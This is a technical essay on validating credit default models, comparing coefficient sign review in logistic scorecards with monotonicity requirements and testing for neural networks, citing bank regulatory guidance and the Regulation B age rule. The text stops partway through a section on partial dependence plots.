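# Can interpretability check a neural credit model the way coefficient review checked a scorecard?

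## What coefficient review checked in a credit model

A credit scoring model uses what a lender knows about a borrower to estimate the probability that the borrower will default, meaning fail to repay a loan on the agreed terms. Banks use these models to approve applications, set limits and interest rates, and calculate how much capital they need against losses. Before a bank relies on a model, validators who did not build it examine it. According to *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of managing model risk at banks, validation has to establish that the model is conceptually sound, that its outcomes are valid, and that the bank keeps monitoring it. A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions and variables make sense, regardless of how well it predicts.

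In coefficient review, a validator reads a regression's coefficients, one per variable, and checks that each has the expected sign. More missed payments should raise the predicted risk, for example, and more income should lower it. A neural network trained on the same loans may have thousands of internal weights, and no single weight determines how missed payments affect the score. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, have produced many tools that might fill this gap. Whether any of them does depends on what coefficient review established, which was a great deal in one respect but less than the signs suggest in others.

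### Scorecards and log-odds

A credit scoring model, or scorecard, gives an applicant points for each characteristic, and the lender compares the total with a cutoff. Lenders had been building these models for more than 50 years when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). Lenders were using them by then for credit cards, car and other instalment loans, mortgages, home equity loans and small business credit.

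The usual statistical engine behind the points is logistic regression. Let p be the probability of default. The odds of default are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A borrower with a 20% probability of default has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. Logistic regression adds up its terms on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of default = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bkxk

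The x's are the borrower's characteristics and the b's are the coefficients, which the fitting procedure chooses to make the historical defaults and repayments as likely as possible. The model converts the log-odds to a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Raising x1 by one unit adds b1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b1. A coefficient of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds of default for each extra unit.

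Scorecard points are these same coefficients in a different unit, with the sign reversed because a high score means low risk. The OCC's bulletin includes an example scorecard on which a score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one. If the builder chooses 20 points to double those odds, a score of 220 corresponds to 120 to 1, and one unit of log-odds is worth 20/ln 2, or about 29 points.

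### A review, line by line

The Croatian National Bank has published a model of this kind along with its coefficient review. Grebenar (2018), in *Behavioural Model of Assessment of Probability of Default*, modelled default among Croatian companies using 69,049 observations from 2011 to 2014 and 144 candidate variables. Before running any regression, Grebenar kept only the 29 variables that had values for at least 80% of firms and a Gini coefficient above 0.3. The Gini coefficient is 0 for a variable that ranks defaulters no better than chance and 1 for one that ranks them perfectly. Where two of the 29 correlated above 60%, Grebenar generally kept only the stronger, which cut the list to eight.

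Grebenar then divided each variable into bands and replaced the raw value with the band's weight of evidence, a recoding common in scorecards. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the band's share of all non-defaulting firms to its share of all defaulting firms. A high value means a safe band, whatever the raw variable measures, so every recoded variable should have a negative coefficient in a model of default. The construction-sector marker, which Grebenar left as 0 or 1, should have a positive coefficient because construction firms defaulted more often.

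| Variable | Expectation on the raw scale | Expected sign after coding | Small firms | Medium and large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue claims (up to 60 days) / credit exposure | lower is safer | − | −0.816 | −0.628 |
| Current assets / short-term liabilities | higher is safer | − | −0.530 | −0.675 |
| Earnings / debt due to lenders | higher is safer | − | −0.482 | −0.744 |
| Accounts payable / sales | lower is safer | − | −0.331 | −0.578 |
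| Operating income / total liabilities | higher is safer | − | −0.252 | not in model |
| After-tax profit plus amortization / net debt | higher is safer | − | −0.223 | not in model |
| Construction sector | construction is riskier | + | +0.234 | +0.383 |

For each variable, Grebenar stated whether a high or a low value should mean less risk, checked that against the default rate in each band, derived the sign the coefficient should have, and compared it with the sign the regression produced. All ten recoded coefficients and both construction coefficients have the expected sign. The four ratios that appear in both models have the same sign in each, which is modest replication because Grebenar fitted the models to different firms.

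The reviewer next checks the size of each coefficient. Weight-of-evidence coding makes size unusually easy to interpret, because a regression on one coded variable alone, fitted to the sample used to set the bands, has a coefficient of exactly −1. In the small-firm model, the coefficient on overdue claims is −0.816, so the variable keeps most of its standalone effect when the others are included. The coefficient on profit relative to net debt is only −0.223, because the other variables account for most of its standalone effect. A coefficient much more negative than −1 would need explaining even though it has the right sign.

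The third check is significance. The overdue-claims coefficient for small firms is 49 times its standard error, so there is little reason to doubt its sign. The construction coefficient for medium and large firms is 0.383 with a standard error of 0.176, estimated from only 4,223 observations. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.73, which corresponds to anything from a 4% increase in the odds to a doubling. The data narrowly support a positive sign but leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

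Variables that fail the review are dropped from the model. Grebenar kept only variables that had the expected sign and were statistically significant, so every row in the final table passes partly because the failures had already been removed. Before dropping a variable, a careful reviewer looks for a coding error, such as a 999 that means "no delinquency on record" but was treated as 999 months in the regression. The reviewer then considers whether correlated or missing variables explain the result, or whether the expectation was wrong.

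### Why one coefficient was enough

If two applicants are identical except that the second has a value of xj higher by d, their log-odds differ by bj × d, because every other term, including those for income, age of account and existing debt, cancels. Probability rises with log-odds, so the sign of bj determines whether a higher xj raises or lowers the probability. This holds for every applicant, including those with combinations of characteristics that the bank has never seen and will not find in any test file.

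That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the direction of an effect, as Grebenar's construction coefficient shows. A small firm with average values on everything else (a weight of evidence of zero throughout) has a predicted default probability of 7.0% outside construction and 8.7% within it, before the later calibration to long-run default rates. If the same firm is in the worst band for overdue claims, the probabilities are 23.5% and 28.0%. Being in construction raises the predicted odds of default by 26% in both cases, but it raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points in the first and 4.5 in the second.

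The guarantee depends on the terms being separate. Suppose a modeller adds a product term, b12x1x2, because missed payments seem to matter more for borrowers who are heavily in debt. The effect of x1 is then b1 + b12x2 per unit, and its sign can depend on the value of x2. A reviewer can still work this out by hand for one product term, or for five. With many, the reviewer can no longer tell the direction of each variable's effect from a single column of signs.

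Recoding weakens the guarantee in a less obvious way, as Grebenar's model shows. A higher ratio of earnings to debt due should mean a lower risk of default. The observed default rates by band, from the lowest ratio upward, were 9.4%, 16.1%, 10.5% and 4.2%. Firms in the lowest band defaulted less than firms in the next one up, perhaps because a ratio below −3 is easiest to reach when the debt is tiny. The coefficient is −0.482, which has the sign that reviewers require, but that sign only means that the model follows the order of the bands' default rates in the data. When a small firm's ratio rises from the lowest band to the second, its predicted odds of default go up by 34%. The ratio of payables to sales has a smaller reversal of the same kind. Grebenar reported both and accepted expectations that held over most of a variable's range, which is defensible. But when variables are coded this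 way, reviewers need the chart of default rates by band to check direction, because the coefficients don't show these reversals.

### When the sign misleads

A coefficient reliably shows what the model does. Reviewers also wanted to use it as evidence about credit risk, but it is much less reliable for that.

Correlated inputs are the textbook trouble. Take two measures of late payment, both standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They correlate at 0.9 with each other. The first correlates at 0.5 with the outcome and the second at 0.4, so each, taken alone, goes with higher risk. In an ordinary linear regression with both, the coefficients have a closed form:

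b1 = (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.14 / 0.19 = 0.74

b2 = (0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.05 / 0.19 = −0.26

The second measure of late payment now appears to reduce risk. Logistic regression has no such formula, but the same thing happens there. The arithmetic is correct, but the coefficient of −0.26 reflects a narrower comparison than the reviewer had in mind. Among borrowers with the *same* value of the first measure, those with more of the second do slightly better in these data. Since the two measures nearly always move together, few borrowers match on the first but differ on the second, so the result is fragile. If the second correlation had been 0.46 instead of 0.40, the second measure's coefficient would have been +0.05.

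A significance test gives limited protection against a wrong sign. With 100 borrowers, the negative coefficient is about 1.3 standard errors from zero and a reviewer would dismiss it, but with 1,000 it is about 4.2 and looks like a real finding. Dropping the second variable appears to solve the problem. The first coefficient becomes 0.5, every remaining sign is right, and the share of variance explained falls only from 26.3% to 25.0%. Grebenar's 60% limit on correlation would have kept these two variables out of the same model. Even at a correlation of 0.6, though, a sign can flip if the second variable is weak enough. If the first variable's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, the second variable's coefficient is negative whenever its own correlation with the outcome is positive but below 0.3.

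A variable missing from the model can do more damage, because a reviewer can't detect the problem from the coefficient table. This could easily happen in lending through a practice described in the OCC's bulletin on scorecards. Loan officers sometimes approve an applicant who scores below the cutoff because they have information outside the model, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. In an invented example, a bad payment record raises the chance of default by 3 percentage points and large deposits lower it by 8. Among approved borrowers, 90% of those with bad records hold such deposits, against 10% of everyone else. A linear model of default that omits deposits will estimate the effect of a bad record as 3 − 8 × (0.9 − 0.1), or −3.4 points. The bad record will appear to reduce risk, and in a large sample the estimate will have a small standard error, with no correlated variable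 in the model to alert the reviewer. The mechanism requires only that loan officers judge well which low-scoring applicants to approve.

### The asthma case

The best-known case of a wrong sign comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model fitted to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its task was to predict which patients would die, so that a hospital could admit those at highest risk and treat others at home. The model gave patients with a history of asthma a *lower* risk of death.

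Physicians know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that the asthmatic patients in the data died less often than other patients because doctors, aware of the risk, had treated them aggressively. The model did not account for this treatment. A hospital that used the model without inspecting it would have given asthmatics lower priority for admission, depriving them of the care that had kept such patients alive.

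The team could see this because they used a generalized additive model, which replaces each term bjxj in a regression with a curve fj(xj) learned from the data and still adds the terms up on the log-odds scale. The version in the pneumonia study also allowed some terms for pairs of variables. If all the curves were straight lines, it would be a linear model again, as *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out, so checking the curves is a more general form of coefficient review. Anyone could see the asthma effect in the additive model, unlike in the neural networks the researchers had trained on the same data in the 1990s. The additive model was also as accurate as the best of those networks, according to the researchers' conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

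The same abstract describes the asthma effect as a true pattern in the data. Held-out patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, so a validator's test of predictive accuracy would have rewarded the model for it. The problem was noticeable because the model had a readable asthma term and a reader knew which direction it should point. If the term had been for an obscure lab value whose effect no doctor had a view on, the model would have displayed the same error and nobody would have objected.

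A reviewer could also see the problem without knowing how to fix it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests adding the missing treatment variable and retraining, after which the asthma term would likely turn positive. This is statistically sound, but treatment comes after the admission decision that the model is supposed to inform, so someone would have to assume a value for it at prediction time. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) instead describes editing a pneumonia model by hand to set the asthma effect to zero. It calls this edit conservative, since one could argue that the effect should be positive. The paper also reports a 4.89% jump in the predicted likelihood of death between the ages of 86 and 87, and describes smoothing the curve from 81 to 87. A check of signs alone would not have caught that jump, because older patients are at higher risk.

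### What the regulators asked for

American bank regulators came close to requiring coefficient review only in discrimination law. The OCC's 1997 bulletin dealt with variables that put a protected group at a disadvantage without mentioning the group. The agency would treat such a variable as justified if it had a statistical relation to loan performance and an "understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". It would be hard to show that a variable met the second condition if nobody could explain the sign of its coefficient. The bulletin also restated a legal limit on the direction of one variable, age. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a statistically sound scorecard may use age, but it may not treat an applicant aged 62 or over less favorably than a younger one because of age.

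The main text on validation came in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance that bankers usually call SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives the full wording. On conceptual soundness, the regulators wanted documentation and empirical evidence for the methods and variables selected. They wanted validators to assess the choice of variables and its effect on the output. Where appropriate, they also wanted sensitivity analysis, which meant changing the inputs a little to check that the output stayed within an expected range, then changing several inputs together to look for unexpected interactions.

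None of this prescribes a sign test. Reviewing coefficients was the obvious way for a bank to comply when the model was a regression, but the expected directions came from the profession and from common sense about credit. Leaving the method open had an advantage, because the sensitivity analysis in SR 11-7 needs only inputs and outputs and so applies to a neural network as well as to a regression. In a 2021 booklet of its examiners' handbook, the OCC warned that conceptual soundness may be hard to evaluate for complex models, including AI, whose theory and logic may not be transparent. It still expected a bank to understand thoroughly how a model reached its conclusions if the bank used it for something as significant as credit underwriting.

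On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook booklet and the 1997 bulletin. The rule on age still stands because it never depended on the bulletin. The new passage on conceptual soundness is three sentences long. In it, the agencies concede that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may matter for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or a comparison with another model. They did not specify which measures they meant or what result would count as a pass. The passage has no counterpart to the 2011 paragraphs on sensitivity analysis.

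So a validator may now cite official guidance when offering an interpretability result in place of a coefficient table, but the guidance has little force. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say it sets no enforceable standards, and they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or legal violations that result from poor model control. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, attributes the lighter approach partly to complaints that examiners and banks were applying the 2011 guidance more prescriptively than intended.

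The principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative (producing content such as text) nor agentic (carrying out tasks on its own). They cover a neural network that turns forty columns of credit-bureau data into a default probability, but not a large language model that reads the application and writes a recommendation. In April the agencies said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of all kinds of AI, and The Daily Record (2026) reported that by June they were questioning lenders privately about it. In Europe, the ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models banks use to calculate capital. The guide's June 2026 update kept explainability as one of the criteria, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

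### Why a neural network has no coefficients to read

A neural network is built from units arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. In a credit model, the last layer adds up its inputs to produce the log-odds of default. Without the nonlinear functions, all the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the network would be a logistic regression.

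Two units are enough to show what the bends do to coefficient review. Let m be an applicant's missed payments in the past year and y the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars:

h1 = max(0, m)

h2 = max(0, m + y − 10)

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.5h1 − 0.8h2

For an applicant who earns $40,000, the second unit stays at zero until the seventh missed payment. Going from no missed payments to two raises the predicted probability of default from 4.7% to 11.9%, as it should. For an applicant who earns $120,000, the second unit is always active, and the same two missed payments lower the probability from 1.0% to 0.5%. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the first two missed payments raise the predicted risk and every later one reduces it.

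A reviewer who looks for the weight on missed payments finds two, one per unit, and both equal +1. Neither weight shows that missed payments raise the log-odds for some applicants and lower them for others. The first unit contributes 1 × 0.5 to the effect of missed payments, and the second contributes 1 × (−0.8), but only for applicants who turn it on. The gradient corresponds to a coefficient. It is the rate at which the output changes as one input rises slightly from its present value. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the coefficient, and it is the same everywhere. Here, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to missed payments is 0.5 where the second unit is off and −0.3 where it is on.

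The size of a weight is no better a guide than its sign. If we double everything that goes into the second unit, so that it computes max(0, 2m + 2y − 20), and halve its outgoing weight to −0.4, every prediction stays the same but the unit's weight on missed payments doubles. Retraining from a different random start will usually give different weights too, possibly with almost the same predictions. In logistic regression, by contrast, one set of coefficients fits the data best, unless some inputs duplicate others or perfectly separate the defaulters from everyone else.

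A reviewer can work through the two-unit example by hand. But a network with ten inputs and a single layer of 64 ReLU units can divide the space of possible applicants into up to 184 billion regions, each with its own ten slopes, though a trained network may have far fewer. A computer can instantly calculate the gradient for any applicant, which gives a sign and a size for each input, as a coefficient table does. Those values hold within that applicant's region, but an applicant in a neighboring region may have the opposite sign for the same input.

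## Writing down the directions a model should respect

A validator reviewing a scorecard only had to know which sign each coefficient should have. With a neural network, the validator also has to specify which applicants to compare, because an input's effect can differ between applicants.

An expected direction is a testable statement about how an input should affect a prediction, such as "if two applicants match on every other input, the one with more missed payments must not have the lower predicted probability of default." It applies to every applicant, so the model fails the test if it ranks even one such pair the wrong way round, which is called a violation. "Missed payments raise risk" is too loose to test, because if a network raised the predicted risk for nine applicants in ten and lowered it for the tenth, two validators could disagree about whether it had failed. The two-unit network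 in the previous section has a violation among applicants who earn $120,000, where two missed payments lower the predicted risk.

An expected direction replaces only the check on a coefficient's sign. A network that ignored missed payments would have no violations, because the expected direction allows equal predictions. The validator needs a separate measure of how much the input matters.

### Three kinds of monotonicity

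A model is monotone in an input if it never violates that input's expected direction. Some credit knowledge concerns two inputs at once, such as the view that a 60-day delinquency is at least as serious as a 30-day one. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) defines one requirement for single inputs and two for pairs. In the formulas below, f is the predicted risk and z is the set of inputs held fixed. The predicted risk can be a probability or a log-odds, because the definitions depend only on which of two applicants has the higher risk.

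Individual monotonicity concerns a single input x:

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′, for every z

Chen and Ye give the example that the probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments. For a differentiable model f, this means the slope ∂f/∂x must never be negative, where x is the number of past-due payments. In a logistic regression, the slope of the log-odds is the coefficient, so this is the same sign check used in scorecard review. Higher income should lower the risk, so the slope for income must never be positive.

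Weak pairwise monotonicity compares a more serious input u with a less serious input v, starting from equal values:

f(u, v + c, z) ≤ f(u + c, v, z) whenever u = v, for every c > 0 and every z

For example, u could count past-due payments in the last two years, and v could count earlier ones. If a borrower has one of each, adding two recent past-due payments should raise the risk at least as much as adding two older ones.

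The restriction to equal starting values comes from *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022), which explains it with credit inquiries, the checks lenders make when someone applies for credit. One recent inquiry should count for at least as much as one old inquiry. But Chen and Ye see no clear ranking between an applicant with five recent inquiries and no old ones and an applicant with two recent and three old. The fifth recent inquiry may add little to the first applicant's risk, and having inquiries in both periods may itself be a warning sign. The validator therefore shouldn't require the model to rank one applicant as riskier than the other.

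Strong pairwise monotonicity drops the restriction:

f(u, v + c, z) ≤ f(u + c, v, z) for every u, every v, every c > 0 and every z

A model should respect the order of inputs that differ in severity. For example, one more delinquency of 60 days or more should raise the predicted risk at least as much as one more of 30 to 59 days, whatever is already on the record.

Chen and Ye give a slope condition for both pairwise requirements, ∂f/∂u ≥ ∂f/∂v. For the strong form it must hold everywhere, and for the weak form only where u = v. The weak version of this check has a gap when the model contains interactions. Suppose a model adds the following to the log-odds for r recent and o old delinquencies, each between zero and two:

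r + o + 0.2(r − o) − 0.1(r − o)³

Wherever r and o are equal, the slope is 1.2 for recent delinquencies and 0.8 for old ones, so the model passes the slope condition. It also ranks one recent delinquency (1.1) above one old one (0.9). But two recent delinquencies add 1.6 and two old ones add 2.4, which violates the definition. The slope condition and the definition are equivalent in an additive model but not in a network, so a network's validator has to compare the pairs of applicants directly.

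Some requirements follow from others. If 90-day delinquencies strongly dominate 60-day ones, and 60-day ones strongly dominate 30-day ones, then 90-day ones strongly dominate 30-day ones, and that pair doesn't need a separate entry. Chen and Ye prove the same for weak requirements only in additive models, so for a network it is safer to write out every weak pair. For two yes/no inputs, the weak and strong forms are the same, because the only possible comparison is between having one and having the other.

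### A borrower who gains by paying later

Chen and Ye use a small invented example to show why the strong form needs its own test. The table gives default probabilities by number of delinquencies, for borrowers with at most two. An additive model's probabilities match the true ones in every cell but one.

| | No 30–59-day delinquencies | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 60-day delinquencies | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
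| One | 0.3 | true 0.35, additive model 0.5 | |
| Two | 0.4 | | |

No borrower in the training data has one 30-day and one 60-day delinquency. The additive model fits every borrower in the data, and for this missing combination it adds 0.3 and 0.2 to predict a default probability of 0.5. It predicts 0.4 for a borrower with two 60-day delinquencies, so a borrower with one of each could improve their score by letting the 30-day delinquency run for another month.

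No accuracy test on similar data would reveal this. Chen and Ye add that the data might never reveal it, since borrowers who understood the rule would avoid the combination that exposes it. The example adds probabilities directly, but adding log-odds, as a scorecard does, doesn't fix the problem. If borrowers with a clean record defaulted 5% of the time instead of never, adding log-odds would give the missing cell a probability of 67%.

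This happens because, in any additive model, the effect of one more 60-day delinquency depends only on how many 60-day delinquencies the borrower already has, and the same goes for 30-day ones. The strong requirement must hold for every combination of the two counts, so the smallest effect of another 60-day delinquency must be at least as large as the largest effect of another 30-day one. In the table, the second 60-day delinquency adds only 0.1, but the first 30-day one adds 0.2.

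Chen and Ye's proposition is the continuous version. Write the additive model's two curves as g(u) for the serious input and h(v) for the less serious one. The strong requirement is that g′(u) ≥ h′(v) for every u and v, and individual monotonicity requires h′(v) ≥ 0. If g′ is zero at even one point, h′ must be zero everywhere, so the less serious input has no effect. The same happens with diminishing marginal effects, where each further delinquency adds less than the one before and the addition shrinks towards zero. Real counts stop at some small number, so the less serious input may still have an effect, but none of its steps can exceed the last and smallest step of the serious one.

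Logistic regression avoids the problem because each additional delinquency adds the same amount as the last. A reviewer could therefore verify the strong requirement by checking that one coefficient was at least as large as the other.

The conflict also appears in fitted models. Chen and Ye trained an additive neural network on 120,969 borrowers from the public Give Me Some Credit dataset and made it satisfy the individual and weak pairwise requirements. In this model, a borrower's first 90-day delinquency adds 1.7 to the log-odds of default, and the second adds only 0.5. One delinquency of each length (30, 60 and 90 days) adds 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. Two 60-day delinquencies and one 90-day delinquency make a worse record but add only 3.4, with 1.7 from the two 60-day delinquencies and 1.7 from the 90-day one. The model therefore puts the odds of default about 65% higher for the borrower with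 the better record.

Chen and Ye's remedy is a network that handles the delinquency counts jointly, but counting the delinquencies differently can also help. Suppose the bank records how many delinquencies lasted at least 30 days and how many of those reached 60. When a 30-day delinquency lasts another month, the first count stays the same and the second rises, so the strong pairwise requirement becomes an ordinary expected direction on the second count. An additive model of these two counts can fit the same five cells by adding 0.2 for the first delinquency, 0.1 for the second, and 0.1 if any reached 60 days. It predicts 0.4 for the missing cell, which is above the true 0.35 but equal to the prediction for two 60-day delinquencies, so the borrower gains nothing by waiting.

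### Choosing which inputs get a direction

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, chose directions for the inputs in five public credit datasets using four criteria: economic reasoning, earlier credit research, the pattern in the training data, and whether the numeric order of the input matches its economic meaning. Koklev required predicted risk to rise with payment delays and debt relative to income, and to fall with credit scores and income. If the evidence for an input was ambiguous or mixed, Koklev left it unconstrained.

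Age is the standard example of a variable with no clear direction. Koklev notes that its effect is often U-shaped or otherwise nonlinear, so either direction would be wrong for part of the range. Koklev's experiments with reversed directions show that imposing the wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy.

The choice is harder when credit knowledge is clear but the data disagree. Chen and Ye observed in 2022 that default rates don't always rise with the number of past-due payments. They suggest that lenders sell delinquent accounts to collection agencies, which press hard for repayment, and that people with a default on record often can't get credit and so never enter the sample. Koklev's criteria would favor leaving such an input unconstrained, while Chen and Ye would impose the direction anyway. Their explanations are plausible, but they did not test them. A bank can often test them, for instance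 by removing the accounts it sold to collectors and checking whether the reversal disappears. If it does, the bank has good grounds for keeping the direction, but if it doesn't, the expectation may be wrong for that portfolio.

The way a bank encodes an input can make a correct direction wrong. For example, risk should fall as the months since the last delinquency increase. If the bank codes "never delinquent" as 999, it correctly places those borrowers at the safe end of the scale. If it codes them as 0, they look like people who missed a payment this month, and a model that follows the direction has to rank them as the riskiest. Categories such as occupation have no order, and Koklev put directions only on numeric inputs. With weight-of-evidence coding, the validator should state the direction on the raw scale, because the coded scale can hide reversals like those in the Croatian model.

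Some inputs can't change alone. The Give Me Some Credit dataset includes monthly income and the ratio of monthly debt payments and living costs to that income. If income rises from $5,000 to $10,000 and the ratio stays at 0.4, the outgoings must have doubled from $2,000 to $4,000. It's still reasonable to expect lower risk, since the borrower has $6,000 left over instead of $3,000, but this isn't the same borrower with a raise. To test the raise itself, the test also has to lower the ratio to 0.2.

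The delinquency counts in that dataset have the same property. One records how often a borrower was 30 to 59 days late "but no worse", so when a delinquency reaches 60 days, it leaves that count and enters the next. The pairwise requirement is necessary because individual monotonicity covers a borrower who has an additional delinquency, but not one whose existing delinquency gets worse.

### Raw inputs or engineered features

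Banks often summarize a payment history before feeding it to the model. Twelve months of credit card utilization, the share of the limit in use, might become an average, a maximum and a trend. The validator then has to decide whether the direction applies to those summaries or to the monthly figures behind them.

Tan (2026) argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* for writing the rule on the monthly figures. If one history is at least as high as another in every month, its risk score must be at least as high too. Averages, maximums and counts of months above a fixed limit all satisfy this rule, because raising any month can't lower them. A model that is monotone in such summaries is therefore also monotone in the raw history.

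With a trend, however, a model can follow the direction set for the feature and still rate a borrower as less risky for having used more credit. Utilization of 20%, 40% and 60% over three months has a slope of 20 points a month. If the first month had been 60% instead, the slope would be zero, and a model that treats a steeper slope as riskier could rate the borrower as safer. Tan excludes trends and balance changes for this reason. Tan also excludes the time since the last delinquency, but this seems unnecessary. If a delinquency means crossing a fixed threshold, raising any month's figure can never make the latest delinquency less recent, so a model that treats a shorter gap as riskier would still respect the direction for the monthly figures.

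Tan favors the stricter rule mainly because it gives rejected applicants consistent explanations. If a lender cites high utilization, the applicant can be sure that higher utilization in some month would not have helped. But a loan officer could reasonably worry more about a borrower who went from 20% to 60% than about one who was already at 60%, and the strict rule forbids that ranking. Tan acknowledges that the excluded trends have predictive value, that lenders usually apply directions only to the summaries, and that no regulator requires more. Either choice is defensible, but the validator has to record which one the bank made, because the same model can pass one test and fail the other.

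### The age rule in US law

American law fixes one direction, the limit on age mentioned in the previous section. It comes from Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The current *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars a scoring system from assigning a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant. The CFPB defines a factor as negative if it is less favorable than the lender's own experience warrants, or less favorable than the factor the lender assigns to the younger age group it favors most.

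Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those from 30 to 49, and 35 points to those from 50 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 35 points, even if the lender's data support only 30, and at least 40 if the data support 40.

Applied to a network, the rule means that no applicant aged 62 or over may have a higher predicted risk than the same applicant would have at any younger age. It doesn't require monotonicity in age, since risk may rise and fall in any pattern below 62. A lender may also favor older applicants. In a network, the most favored age might be 35 for one applicant and 55 for another. The official commentary has no example of this; it explains the rule with points and with separate scorecards for different age groups. Testing each applicant against their own most favored age is the cautious reading, since a model that passes will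 also pass on average. Some comparisons will involve impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with a 30-year-old credit card account, and the validator should decide in advance whether those count.

The same section also bars a lender from penalizing an applicant because their only earned income comes from a part-time job. If a network has an input for part-time work, the validator can test compliance with this rule too.

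The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the main changes ended liability under the regulation for neutral practices with unequal effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The age rule was not among them. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the amendments, as does a second, filed in Massachusetts on October 29, in which the center represents the plaintiffs (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The age rule should survive whether or not the amendments are overturned, since it was in the regulation before them and is still there.

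### A register of directions

The validator should write the directions down and date them before seeing how the network responds. Afterwards, it is too easy to find a reason for whatever the network does. Here is what a register for the ten inputs of Give Me Some Credit might contain:

| Input | Required response of predicted risk | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Card and credit-line balances / limits | rises | |
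| Times 90 or more days late | rises | strongly dominates 60–89 days |
| Times 60–89 days late, no worse | rises | strongly dominates 30–59 days |
| Times 30–59 days late, no worse | rises | loses one when a delinquency passes 60 days |
| Debt payments and living costs / income | rises | moves when income moves |
| Monthly income | falls | test with the ratio fixed, then with outgoings fixed |
| Age | no higher at 62 or over than at any younger age | legal limit; no direction otherwise |
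| Open loans and credit lines | none | few may mean little history, many may mean heavy borrowing |
| Mortgages and real estate loans | none | mixes wealth with debt |
| Dependents | none | no settled expectation |

Koklev also gave six of these ten inputs a direction, five rising and one falling. Across Koklev's five datasets, 63 of 125 inputs had a direction, ranging from 4 of 20 in a German consumer dataset to 41 of 64 in a set of Polish company accounts.

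For the other half of the inputs, no response by the network can count as a violation. An odd regression coefficient on one of these inputs could at least prompt a question, but the validator will see an odd response from a network only by looking for it.

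## Testing which way a neural network responds

A validator can test expected directions without knowing what any unit inside the network represents. The simplest tests use only the network's predictions. Stronger ones also use its weights, and the strongest can prove that the network has no violation anywhere in a stated range. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much the tests differ:

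log-odds of default = −6 + 0.8d + 1.2v − ReLU(d + v − 5)

Here d is the number of missed payments, from 0 to 4, and v is card utilization in quarters of the limit, so v = 4 means the applicant has used the whole limit. The last term is zero until d + v passes 5, and then grows by one for each further unit. Predicted risk should rise with both inputs. The network gives these probabilities of default:

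| Share of limit in use | No missed payments | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 11.9% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| 75% | 8.3% | 16.8% | 31.0% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 31.0% | 26.9% |

Predicted risk rises with utilization in every column, as expected, but it doesn't always rise with missed payments. For an applicant at the limit, a fourth missed payment lowers the predicted probability of default from 31% to 27%, which is below the prediction for an applicant with one missed payment.

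### Averaged curves

The most familiar check is a partial dependence plot. To draw one for missed payments, the validator sets d to 0 for every applicant in a sample, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. The validator then repeats this for other values of d and plots the averages as a curve.

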